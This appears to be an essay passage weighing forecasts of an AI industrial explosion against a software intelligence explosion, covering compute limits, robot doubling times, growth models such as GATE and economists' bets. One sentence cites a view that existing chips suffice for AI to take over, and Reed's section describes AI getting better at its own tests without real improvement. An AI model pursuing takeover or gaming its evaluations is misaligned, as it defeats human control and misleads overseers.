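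### Why automation leaves the wait for compute

Nesov doesn't think people are the main source of delay in building models. Much of the time is spent waiting for chips to finish a training run, and an automated laboratory would have to wait too. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence, although he describes the opposite view as almost the default story of AI progress.

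Nesov doubts that developers could shorten the wait by training smaller models. He thinks today's leading models are probably not quite capable enough to learn to run the cycle, and the models that very likely will be are bigger. Specialised chips that generate text faster wouldn't help much either, because a given training run takes the same number of operations on any hardware, and the company still has to obtain the compute.

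That leaves building more chips, but Nesov expects a shortage of EUV machines to slow the growth of compute at about the time AI learns to run the cycle. A training system a thousand times the size of the largest he expects in 2031 would draw 10 terawatts, far more electricity than the world now uses.

AI research stays slow in Nesov's scenario because the models able to run the training cycle arrive only near the end of the fast growth in compute, and they are so large that training them uses up the extra compute. Automation could come sooner. Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), believes that AI research will become fully automated in the present era. If this happened in 2027 and compute then grew 2.5-fold a year for three more years, the total increase would be about 16-fold. A company that used all of the increase to shorten its training cycle could in principle cut it from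 three months to six days, which would allow many more attempts at finding a better way to learn.

### Why factories can live with slow learners

Slow learning is much less of a problem in a factory than in a laboratory. A factory repeats the same tasks, so AI can learn a job once, however slowly, and then do it in thousands of places. In research, each solved problem leads to a new one, so AI has to keep learning.

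The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point about office work in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 100,000 to a million times as much. Even then, each further professional skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and grading rules, and the model may attempt each exercise hundreds or thousands of times. Educating a person this way would be impractical, but a company has to do it only once for a model and can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

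Dwarkesh's figures for robots are less encouraging for Nesov. A person can learn to operate a humanoid robot or a robot arm by remote control within hours. AI developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but robots still can't perform complex, open-ended tasks. Similarly, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and even if sixteen years of general experience count as practice, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data.

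This makes the move from AGI to useful robots one of the weaker steps in the scenario. AI has to learn slowly enough to delay its own research for more than a decade, yet quickly enough to master physical work in the two to three years that Nesov allows. At three months per round of training, that is only eight to twelve rounds. Binder thinks that AI able to do mental work could also do physical work, because the machinery it would need is relatively easy to build. But even if a robot hand is easy to build, AI still has to learn to use it.

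The two requirements are still compatible. People already do the physical jobs, so developers know what counts as success and can often check it automatically, for instance by testing whether a bolt is tight. Working robots also produce more training data. Someone looking for an unknown learning algorithm has neither advantage. Therefore, AI systems that learn slowly could plausibly master factory work well before they found a way to learn faster, although three years looks optimistic.

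### Nesov's dates

| Stage | Time after the previous stage | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates model-building | | 2028–2032 |
| Robots become useful for almost all work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Robot industry matches human industry | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| Compute buildout reaches 1,000 times its earlier scale | about 10 years | 2044–2050 |

Once robots can do almost any job, Nesov expects demand to far exceed supply, as happened with AI chips after ChatGPT. Manufacturers would convert existing factories to robot production until they ran out of capacity to convert. The compute buildout is slowing at that stage because people can't expand the supply chain fast enough, but robot production would keep growing because by then the robots could do much of that work themselves.

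Nesov uses the car industry, which has yearly revenue of $2 trillion to $3 trillion, as a guide to the scale at which this would happen. A rough calculation suggests that the scale is about right. If robots sold for $30,000 each, sales of $2.5 trillion would mean about 83 million robots a year. A robot working around the clock works about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. If it also worked as well as a person, one year's production would do the work of about 350 million people, about a tenth of the world's workforce.

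From then on, Nesov assumes that the robot industry doubles about once a year, as in Binder's estimate. Ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, move the dates from 2034–2039 to 2044–2049, a year short of his upper figure. The gaps between the stages total 15 to 18 years, so the title's "twenty years" is rounded up.

The final stage takes more than half of the total time, so the date depends most on the doubling time. If robots and factories took two years to double, the thousandfold increase would arrive between 2054 and 2059. A slower conversion of existing industry would delay it less. Nesov allows three to five years for this conversion, although he says the comparable change in chip production took five to six. Allowing five to six years would add one to two years to the total.

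### How long would a breakthrough take?

Nesov expects takeoff somewhat before compute has grown the full thousandfold, probably between 2040 and 2045. More compute shortens the training cycle, so slow-learning AIs do more research each year. Eventually they discover how to learn as fast as they think, which allows a software-driven takeoff to begin.

Suppose research speed rises in proportion to compute, and compute doubles every year. The amount of research done after *t* years, counted in years of work at the starting speed, is then:

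R = (2^t − 1) / ln 2

The first year brings about 1.4 years' worth of research at the starting speed, and the tenth brings about 740. The breakthrough arrives after about 6.1 years if it needs 100 years of research at the starting speed, and after about 9.4 years if it needs 1,000. Making the problem ten times as hard adds only a little over three years, because most of the research happens in the last few doublings.

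Nesov can therefore be fairly confident about the date without knowing how hard the problem is. If the explosion starts between 2034 and 2039, the easier breakthrough comes between 2040 and 2045 and the harder one between 2043 and 2048. Both fit his dates, but only if a thousand times the compute makes research a thousand times as fast.

### Does more compute speed up research in proportion?

A thousandfold speed-up would cut a three-month training run to about two hours. Epoch AI describes an obstacle to this, the "latency wall", in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. In each step of training, a batch of text passes through the model's layers in order, and the corrections then pass back through them. The next step needs the corrected weights, so it can't start early. Each step takes some minimum time however many chips share the work, and larger models need more operations in sequence.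 Developers can process more text in each step and take fewer steps, but this helps only up to a point.

For example, suppose a 90-day run consists of 100,000 steps, and no step can take less than a second. Even with unlimited chips, the run would still take at least 28 hours, so it could be at most about 80 times as fast.

A laboratory could use the remaining chips to run many experiments at once. That would help if the breakthrough were a matter of trying enough ideas, especially ideas that researchers could test on small models. But in Nesov's scenario, AI research starts out slow because each discovery depends on the one before it. That dependence is also a reason to doubt that running a thousand times as many experiments at once would make research a thousand times as fast.

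If research speed grows as compute raised to a power *a*, the time to the breakthrough becomes log₂(1 + a × R × ln 2) / a years. When *a* is 1, research speed grows in proportion to compute.

| Speed-up from 1,024 times the compute | Time for 100 years of research | Time for 1,000 years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024-fold (a = 1) | 6.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 32-fold (a = 0.5) | 10.3 years | 16.9 years |
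| 5.7-fold (a = 0.25) | 16.8 years | 29.8 years |

In the middle row, the easier breakthrough arrives between 2044 and 2049 and the harder one between 2051 and 2056. In the bottom row, the harder one could take until the late 2060s. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wild disagreement among experts about how much a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, would accelerate progress. Nesov's claim that takeoff will certainly be feasible by 2050 therefore seems too strong. The limit of 2060 that he also gives in the comments on his post is easier to defend.

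### An upper bound with even odds of something faster

Nesov doesn't expect events to take this long. He gives a 50 per cent chance of takeoff by 2032, before any industrial explosion. The later dates are an upper bound because they assume that nobody finds a better way for AI to learn until robots have supplied enough compute for the clumsy way to work. A breakthrough could come at any time, and he thinks existing chips would be enough to get AI past the point where it could take over.

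These odds also limit how likely the industrial explosion is to come first. The chance of getting past 2032 without a takeoff is at most 50 per cent, and a breakthrough could still come before the industrial explosion starts. If the chance of a breakthrough were 5 per cent a year, for example, the chance of reaching 2039 without a takeoff would be about 35 per cent. That 35 per cent includes cases where bans or wars prevent both explosions.

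Nesov assumes no ban, pause or other disruption. One commenter found the reasoning otherwise sound but added that governments would have to let the robots keep doubling and that there could be no world war. Another questioned whether there is a breakthrough to find, since AI might adopt the lessons of biology, become mildly superhuman and then run into diminishing returns. In that case, no amount of compute would bring about the takeoff, and the industrial explosion might be the only one.

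### Could AI learn faster before the robots arrive?

AI companies are already trying to achieve continual learning, in which a model updates its weights as it works without damaging its existing skills. A commenter doubted that this one shortcoming could hold back progress for a decade or more when so many people, and increasingly AI systems, are working on it. Nesov replied that the problem is very old and that another fifteen years without a solution wouldn't be very surprising. He noted that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in some sense took more than sixty years to invent.

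The transformer is a poor example of a long wait for an idea. Another commenter noted that even a minimal transformer has tens of millions of parameters, too many for early computers to train. On this view, the idea appeared when the hardware could support it. If algorithmic progress depends on compute in this way, continual learning is most likely to appear during the years of fast compute growth before 2032, and progress should slow afterwards. This is consistent with Nesov's odds, since he puts half the probability of takeoff before 2032 partly because more compute may make new ideas workable.

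The newsletter Interconnects suggests that AI may not need a new idea. If developers keep scaling up present systems, the result will eventually be indistinguishable from the way people learn. Dwarkesh uses a formula for how models improve, the Chinchilla scaling law, to argue that size alone can't close the gap:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a fixed amount of compute optimally between N and D, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would reduce the parameter term to zero. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its former size without making the model any worse, which corresponds to about 8.5 times less data. Dwarkesh rounds this to ten. He estimates that people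 learn from thousands to millions of times less data than models do, so even an infinitely large model would fall far short of human data efficiency.

This is a good argument against expecting larger models to need as little training data as people. It is weaker against Interconnects, because the formula doesn't measure how well a finished model picks up a task from the notes and examples it is given. If that ability keeps improving, a model could learn a lot on the job without changing its weights, and the slow training cycle would matter less.

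A new architecture might also fix both problems at once. In the discussion of *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that brains need far less data and computation than artificial networks. An architecture that learned from little data might therefore also need little computation to train, which would end the slow cycle of new models. Such a discovery would undermine Nesov's scenario, though it may not come in time.

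### Can developers train AI to be a better researcher?

A reader of Nesov's post asked him about another of Dwarkesh's arguments, that much of the research into pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) is easy to turn into exercises. For example, a model could practise training a small language model to a given accuracy with as little compute as possible, and the score is simple to check. Even research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, may be partly trainable, since a model could practise predicting whether an improvement found in a network of 100 million parameters will still work at 10 billion.

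AI agents have already had some success at this kind of work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. As of April 2026, METR (2026) counted four recent contributions from AI agents. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* gives a reason to expect slower progress on longer projects. Models have improved steadily at coding and proving theorems but have lagged in writing and long-term research taste. The paper suggests that this kind of taste depends on how much control an agent has over its own exploration before it receives feedback.

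Nesov replied that better taste wouldn't remove the bottleneck. However well a model chooses its experiments, it can absorb what it discovers only when the next model is trained. Even an extremely smart model would start from what humanity already knows and soon reach the limit of how far it could go from there.

This answers the point about taste but not the one about pretraining. If researchers can train an equally good model with a hundredth of the compute, the run can take a hundredth of the time on the same chips, subject to the latency wall. This would shorten the cycle as much as a hundredfold increase in chips, or nearly seven of Nesov's ten doublings. Dwarkesh thinks improvements of this order are plausible. He cites the AI company Magic, which announced it had matched the leading open-source base models with half the compute used for GPT-3, a model from 2020, at a present cost of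 roughly $500,000.

Companies may prefer to spend such savings on larger models, as they usually have, which would leave the cycle as long as before. But if the length of the cycle became the main limit on progress, they would have a strong reason to shorten it instead. Cheap pretraining is therefore a more serious threat to the scenario than Nesov concedes, because it could remove much of the wait even if nobody solved continual learning.

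### Would robots have to pay for themselves first?

Other critics think robots will arrive sooner than Nesov expects. One expects mass production of robots to begin before AGI makes them profitable, because investors and governments will pay for an industry they consider strategically critical, as they have done with data centres. Another notes that the robot industry has grown fivefold in twenty years to about $50 billion, and cites optimistic forecasts of $2.5 trillion by 2035.

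Buyers of humanoid robots are already making some of this early investment. According to *Financial Times* figures cited by a commenter, about 85 per cent of humanoid robots are sold in China, where education and research account for about three-quarters of demand. The buyers include government-backed training centres, which sell the data they collect back to the manufacturers. This demand can pay for learning, but the market is still far smaller than the car industry.

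Nesov replied that data centres for AI also existed before ChatGPT, but spending on them did not reach a trillion dollars a year until some years after AI had become profitable to run and investors could see a very large market. He expects the same of robots, with some production before they become generally useful and enormous expansion afterwards. The $2.5 trillion forecast is close to his own, since he expects robots to match the car industry between 2034 and 2039. To reach $2.5 trillion by 2035, the robot industry would have to grow by more than 50 per cent a year, compared with about 8 per cent over the past two decades.

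Early investment could still save time. If factories for motors, gears and sensors already existed when AGI arrived, converting industry might take two years instead of five. An earlier robot boom would also make the industrial explosion more likely to come first, because it would leave less time for someone to discover fast learning beforehand.

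## Could automating the whole economy matter more than automating AI research?

In Nesov's scenario, an industrial explosion comes first because AI research stalls. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, all formerly of Epoch AI, also emphasize industry, but for a different reason. They think research was never the most valuable thing to automate, and that AI keeps improving because the wider economy supplies chips, data and paying customers.

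### The horsepower comparison

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu said that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines multiplied physical power, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed in the same period, and people moved to cities. An account based on horsepower alone would miss much of what made growth accelerate. He expects very smart AI to be one of many changes.

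The comparison with the steam engine is weakened by the fact that AI could do much of the thinking behind the accompanying changes, such as drafting company law and planning railways, which people previously had to do themselves. The comparison holds better if most of the delay comes from things that thinking can't speed up, such as construction or political consent.

In a 2025 conversation with Erdil, Barnett objected to the popular image of advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a data centre". Biological researchers earn only a small fraction of all wages. Far more of the economy consists of extracting resources, manufacturing things and repairing them, so he expects most of AI's value to come from work like that. Erdil argued similarly that mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks. Also in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman, two other Epoch AI researchers, discussed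 whether AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis within five years. By Erdil's argument, such a proof would not obviously lead to more steel or housing.

Pay is a worse guide to the value of AI research. Barnett argues that an AI company wouldn't use much of its compute for biology, because other people would get most of the benefit. But a company whose AI improves its next model keeps much of the benefit, so it may automate AI research early even though few people work in the field.

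Besiroglu's other argument concerns compute. By his count, training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude in about a decade, and a major new ability, such as mastering complex games or using language, appeared roughly once every three orders of magnitude. He saw room for three or four more before data centres, power supply and chip factories took a sizeable share of world output, which at the old rate is enough for one more major ability. Further advances would need a bigger economy, which he would expect broad automation to produce.

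The dates that went with these arguments now look late, though the argument about where the value lies doesn't depend on them. Erdil expected AI that could do literally all remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu about five years sooner. One of Erdil's reasons was that AI agents were poor at simple, extended tasks. Claude spent days stuck in a cave in a Pokémon game, although it could have told a human player how to get out. Agents have improved a great deal since then. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes Claude Opus 4.6 as clearly better at real-world tasks than a model released less than three months earlier.

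### When machines count as workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set out the growth theory behind this position in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They call growth explosive if world output in some year is at least 30 per cent above its previous peak, which is about ten times the usual growth rate. They start from a common account of economic history. For most of history, extra output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth slowly accelerated. This loop broke around 1900, because richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can use its profits to buy more AI workers.

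Their simpler model leaves technology fixed:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers (human or AI) and K is all other capital. Today L grows only as fast as the population. Once AI can do human work, L also grows by the amount invested in AI workers divided by *c*, the cost of one. Doubling L and K together doubles output, as in the AK model, so growth settles at a constant rate. With American figures for labour and capital, that rate exceeds 30 per cent a year if:

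c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate *c* from the brain's computing speed, which by one guess is about 10^15 operations a second. Hardware that fast cost roughly $15,000 in 2023. At that price, an economy needs to invest only 20 per cent of its output, which is normal for Western countries.

But the $15,000 covers only the AI, not a robot body. If a robot costs another $30,000, the economy has to invest about 43 per cent of its output to reach the same growth rate. If the robot works around the clock and so replaces four people, the cost per worker drops to about $11,000 and the required share to 16 per cent. For physical work, the result depends heavily on how many hours a day robots can be useful.

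Growth in this model is fast but doesn't accelerate. For that, Erdil and Besiroglu add research:

Y = A × K^β

K now includes AI workers and robots, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1 per cent. The economy also spends part of its output on research, which raises A, though ideas get harder to find as A rises. Let *r* be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates if *r* + β is greater than 1, because doubling both K and research spending then eventually more than doubles output, so the next doubling comes sooner. For the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu take *r* to be about 0.32, from earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

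| What machines take over | β | r + β | Output after doubling capital and research spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.6 times | Fades |
| Research and most production | 0.68 | 1.00 | 2 times | Steady |
| Research and all production | 1.00 | 1.32 | 2.5 times | Accelerates |

The top row applies the formula to an economy in which people still do all the production and capital earns its usual third of income. With these numbers, automating research alone cannot make the economy's growth accelerate, however clever the researchers are, which supports the broad-automation view. The middle row marks the limit for full automation. Even full automation doesn't make growth accelerate if land, minerals and other things that nobody can make more of account for more than about a third of production.

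Much depends on the value of *r*, which describes research across the whole American economy, done mostly by people. If the figure for AI-run research were above 0.67, the top row would accelerate too, and the returns to work on AI algorithms could well be higher than those to research on crop yields, for example. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls this paper and an earlier report by Tom Davidson useful as thought experiments but limited in method. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

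### What happens in GATE

*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 economic model, extends this kind of growth theory with a loop in which AI's extra output pays for more compute. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, hardware and software research, and ordinary capital.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, with the model's default settings, economic growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. These results surprised the model's builders.

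A simplified example shows how partial automation could have such a large effect. Suppose every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions. AI takes over 30 per cent of the tasks, and the workers who did them move to the other 70 per cent. Each remaining task now has 1.43 times as many workers, so output can rise by 43 per cent if there are enough machines and materials. Growth is about 20 per cent a year if this takes two years, and 2.4 per cent a year if it takes fifteen. If the displaced workers never find other jobs, output in this example doesn't rise. GATE models only the extremes of perfect reallocation and permanent unemployment, not the cases in between.

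In the model's basic version, the planner foresees exactly how AI will pay off and invests accordingly. Real investors lack this foresight and may doubt that the next tenfold increase in compute will automate anything valuable. An optional setting adds this uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment and slow automation. Another makes the planner underinvest in research, as companies do when competitors can copy their discoveries. The high-growth results therefore describe what a very well-informed investor would find worthwhile, rather than forecasting what markets will do.

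GATE also leaves out two things that matter for which explosion comes first. It doesn't include shortages of training data, although Erdil and Barnett think data on practical skills is one of the main things AI lacks. It also doesn't distinguish mental tasks from manual ones, so automating half of all tasks has the same effect in the model whether it takes no robots or hundreds of millions.

Erdil and Barnett doubt that robots will take over physical work early. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless are often the hardest for machines. Evolution refined the way people handle objects over a very long time, and almost everyone can do it well. It never optimised people for chess, which is why machines needed about 100,000 times as much computing to go from a decent club player to a world champion. Barnett's proposed test for robots is assembling IKEA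 furniture. If physical work is automated last, broad automation would begin in offices, and the industrial explosion would have to wait until machines mastered the skills they find hardest.

### Does superintelligence need practice?

Reed gives a reason for AI progress itself to depend on the wider economy. Models get good at what they can practise, he argues, and for most work the material to practise on doesn't exist. Programming is an exception because code is text and the internet has an enormous amount of it. There is plenty of commentary on closing a business deal or choosing between drone designs, but almost no record of people doing the work step by step, so a model that learned more from each example would still lack examples to learn from. Reed compares training on such commentary to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

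Simulation is the obvious substitute, but Reed has two objections to it. The first is that an AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether simulated practice is improving its real performance. Even in programming, he reports, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems. His second objection, which he considers more speculative, is the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that some information comes into existence only when people make choices. For example, a simulation can't contain customers' reactions to a new product before the product exists. A sealed data centre would therefore produce what Reed calls a "Goodhart Singularity", in which AI keeps getting better at its own tests but not at much else.

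People starting an unfamiliar job also lack practice, but they learn. If automated researchers discovered how to make AI learn that way, it could start work outside the data centre without practice and catch up quickly. Reed doubts that they could identify a good learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. The transformer is at least a partial counterexample, because its inventors tested it mainly on translation and it turned out to work for images, protein structures and much else. Reed's argument gives stronger support to the claim that superintelligence won't have every skill when it leaves the laboratory than to the claim that it must take many years to acquire them.

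Reed's argument also supports something less specific than an industrial explosion. AI could get the practice he has in mind from hospitals, law firms and shops, and he suggests that AI companies might take over whole lines of business to get it. Hardly any of that requires robots that build robots. If he is right, the "turbocharged economy" that Forethought describes would come before superintelligence, whether or not factories had begun to reproduce themselves.

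### Why many economists expect 4 or 5 per cent

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish about AI and say its capabilities are already exploding. But they think economic growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline.

They recommend first asking how rich people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. A country growing at 4.7 per cent a year becomes twice as rich in that time. At 16.6 per cent it becomes ten times as rich, and a hundred times as rich after thirty years. This is a useful check on casual talk of 15 or 20 per cent growth, but it isn't evidence against such growth, because people in 1700 would have found today's incomes just as hard to believe.

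Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion, but they doubt its conditions will be met, and they think all of them must hold at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines make. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of value. And automated research has to make technology advance explosively.

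The condition about spending is the least intuitive. GDP growth is roughly an average of growth in each sector, weighted by how much people spend there. If automated goods make up 10 per cent of spending and their output grows 50 per cent a year, they add 5 percentage points to growth. But automation also makes these goods cheaper, and if their share of spending falls to 2 per cent, the same 50 per cent adds only 1 point. Most spending then goes to things machines can't yet do, where growth is slow. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and agriculture is the usual example. Farms are far more productive than they were in 1800, but food is a much smaller part of the economy.

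The economist Charles Jones has tried to put numbers on the problem. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one of his illustrations, in which AI replaces all mental labour, half of everything that goes into production, and GDP rises by only 19 per cent. A standard formula reproduces that figure:

output multiple = (1 / (1 − m))^(σ / (1 − σ))

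Here *m* is the share of inputs that becomes unlimited and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. With *m* at one half, output rises 19 per cent if σ is 0.2, doubles if σ is 0.5, and rises sixteenfold if σ is 0.8. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on σ, and no economy has had unlimited mental labour from which to measure it.

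Jones's illustration also describes something close to an intelligence explosion without an industrial one, because physical work is unchanged. If σ is low, Besiroglu is right that intelligence alone achieves little. Most of the growth then comes only once machines can do the physical half of the work, so people who expect little growth from software have a strong reason to follow progress in robotics.

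Many companies have also been slow to adopt AI. In a survey cited in the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, only about a third of respondents said their companies had begun to scale up their AI programmes, while most companies were still experimenting or running pilots.

### Would slow growth rule out an early industrial explosion?

The economists' forecast conflicts with an early industrial explosion less than it seems to, because a sector that doubles every year can stay small for a long time. Nesov expects robot production to match the car industry's sales of about $2.5 trillion, or roughly 2 per cent of world output, between 2034 and 2039. The first doubling after that would add about 2 percentage points to that year's growth, the second 4 and the third 8. With ordinary growth of about 3 per cent, the third doubling would bring world growth into double digits between 2037 and 2042, about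 when Moll and Imas's period of 10 to 15 years ends (2036 to 2041). Falling robot prices would delay the effect on GDP further, just as cheap food shrank farming's share of the economy.

If Moll and Imas are right, an industrial explosion won't transform the economy by the early 2030s, but robot factories could already be doubling every year in the mid-2030s.

Those who expect explosive growth also dispute the forecast itself. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many objections lack numbers. A bottleneck will slow growth, but a critic who wants to rule out 30 per cent growth has to show that the bottleneck would keep growth below that rate. When they added a delay of a few years between investing in AI workers and having them, the growth rate fell only slightly.

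Binder's calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests a reply to the Baumol objection about spending. The economy in the calculation doubles every year because it concentrates production in the sectors that matter most for reproducing itself. Mines supply steelworks, steelworks supply robot factories, and the robots go to work in new mines. GDP includes investment, so it would rise even if consumers never bought a robot. This weakens the objection for as long as the expansion lasts, but somebody still has to pay for the expansion. Private investors would want to know who will eventually buy the factories' output, while a government that wanted an army of drones might fund the expansion without expecting to find buyers.

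Growth models may also underestimate how much AI can speed up the work people still do. Coey points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that these models usually treat each task as done either by a person or by a machine, but people often work with AI on the same task. If AI helps an electrician find a fault in ten minutes instead of an hour, it eases the bottleneck without replacing anyone.

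The optimists' case is least developed on physical work. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* finds that they tend to assume much more brainpower will solve robotics, but say little about how. If robots improve mainly through trial and error in the real world, extra brainpower will help less than they expect. Binder's estimate assumes full automation, so it doesn't settle how much extra brainpower would help.

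In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho that, by the end of 2033, American GDP per person will rise at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a single year. At those odds, the optimists need a 20 per cent chance of being right to break even. Robin Hanson supports the sceptical side, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). His position is consistent with his factory argument, which allows about a century for the explosion to begin.

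Barnett has a longer bet that comes closer to testing for an industrial explosion. Under the terms in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, he wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 per cent before 2043. Energy is the better measure for this purpose because a billion new robots would need electricity, whereas statisticians may struggle to value free software when they measure output.

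Sevilla and Edelman forecast growth of about 10 per cent a year by 2035, which falls between the two camps. They joked that economists would call this insanely high and AI researchers insanely low. They expect AI to spread quickly because companies can add new abilities to products that people already use, with serious delays coming from infrastructure and training. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their views on AI.

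### Where AI's revenue came from in 2026

If AI's value lies mostly in ordinary work across the economy, its revenue should eventually come from there. Erdil already treats revenue as better evidence than mathematics scores. In 2023 he thought leading labs might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year within ten years. By 2025 he expected them to reach that range in 2028 or 2029, and he called the earlier forecast his most informative mistake. Besiroglu said that OpenAI earning $100 billion a year wouldn't change his mind much, but $500 billion would.

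So far AI revenue is growing very fast, but from a narrow base. Todd finds that revenue at the leading AI companies seems to be accelerating, mainly because of Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, writes that the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public shows explosive revenue growth, alongside risks that include dependence on coding. Reed's argument would lead us to expect this dependence, since coding is the field with the most material to practise on. It fits Barnett's argument less well, because AI's first great commercial success is in the skill closest to AI research.

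But some coding revenue comes from outside the technology industry. When a supermarket chain pays for AI to rewrite its stock-control software, the payment counts as coding revenue, though the benefit is fewer empty shelves. Separating this revenue from the technology industry's would require knowing customers' industries as well as what they use the models for.

AI's effect on the wider economy is easier to see in the building of data centres than in the use of AI. AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters to September 2026, according to figures that EconoTimes reports from *Business Today*. That is a very large share of current growth, which Moll and Imas put at about 2 per cent a year. But the figure measures construction and equipment purchases, and would be the same if the chips then sat idle. The contribution would also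 fall to zero if spending stopped rising, even if it stayed high. The economist Gad Levanon expects a second boom, in which companies build what the new capacity makes possible, including robots and driverless trucks. Even so, he forecasts average growth of only 3 to 4 per cent a year through 2031, provided there is no recession.

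## How quickly could robots and factories multiply?

The world's robots last took six years to double in number. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots that build more robots could double in about one year at first, and eventually in days or weeks. In what they call a rough research note, they divide the industrial explosion into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines do the building.

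### AI-directed human labour

Before robots can replace manual workers, AI could make those workers more productive. A warehouse worker might wear a phone so that an AI system can watch through its camera and suggest better ways to do the job. The same system could reorganise the whole warehouse and coordinate hundreds of people on a complicated project. None of this needs new kinds of machinery, so it could spread quickly. Davidson and Hadshar think it might raise physical output about tenfold.

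| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People whose office jobs AI has taken move to manual work |

Multiplied together, these factors give 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

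The gain from better-run firms is the largest of the three and looks the least well supported. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder uses official American statistics on productivity differences between factories. A plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as good management and research. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. On these figures, better management would add about 17 per cent to output, whereas the tenfold estimate depends on a gain of 200 per cent.

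The manual workforce is also unlikely to double. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so it would not double even if every office worker switched to manual work. It might double in a rich country, but the new workers would need tools and machines. In a textbook model where labour earns 70 per cent of income, doubling the number of workers without adding machines raises output by only about 62 per cent.

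The gain from better workers has more support, although it may overlap with the gain from better firms, since well-run firms train people well. If better workers contribute a factor of 1.5, better firms 1.2 and extra workers 1.3, output would rise to about 2.3 times its starting level. That would still be a very large gain within a few years. But it would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. It also would not be an industrial explosion, because people would still do the work.

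### From six years to one

In the second stage, robots do all the physical work of making more robots. A network of factories would reproduce as a whole by making the parts for the machines that make the parts, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

Engineers have studied this requirement for decades under the name of closure. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a design study, describes closure as an automated system's ability to supply itself with every material, part and assembly technique it needs. If robot factories could make everything except precision gears, they could expand until they had bought up the world's gears, and then grow only as fast as the gear makers. Binder is more hopeful about labour. If people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because the people robots have replaced can move to the remaining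 task. A small gap in automation therefore stops growth only late, which leaves time to close it.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI to control it.

One way to estimate the speed is to calculate how long factories take to produce their own value. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to about 48 per cent of the value of its buildings and machines, so it would need about two years to reproduce them. The estimate grows when construction time is included, because complex factories often take more than a year to build. Running factories day and night would shorten it, and Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman management might shorten it by a further factor of two to four. Overall, they estimate about a year or less.

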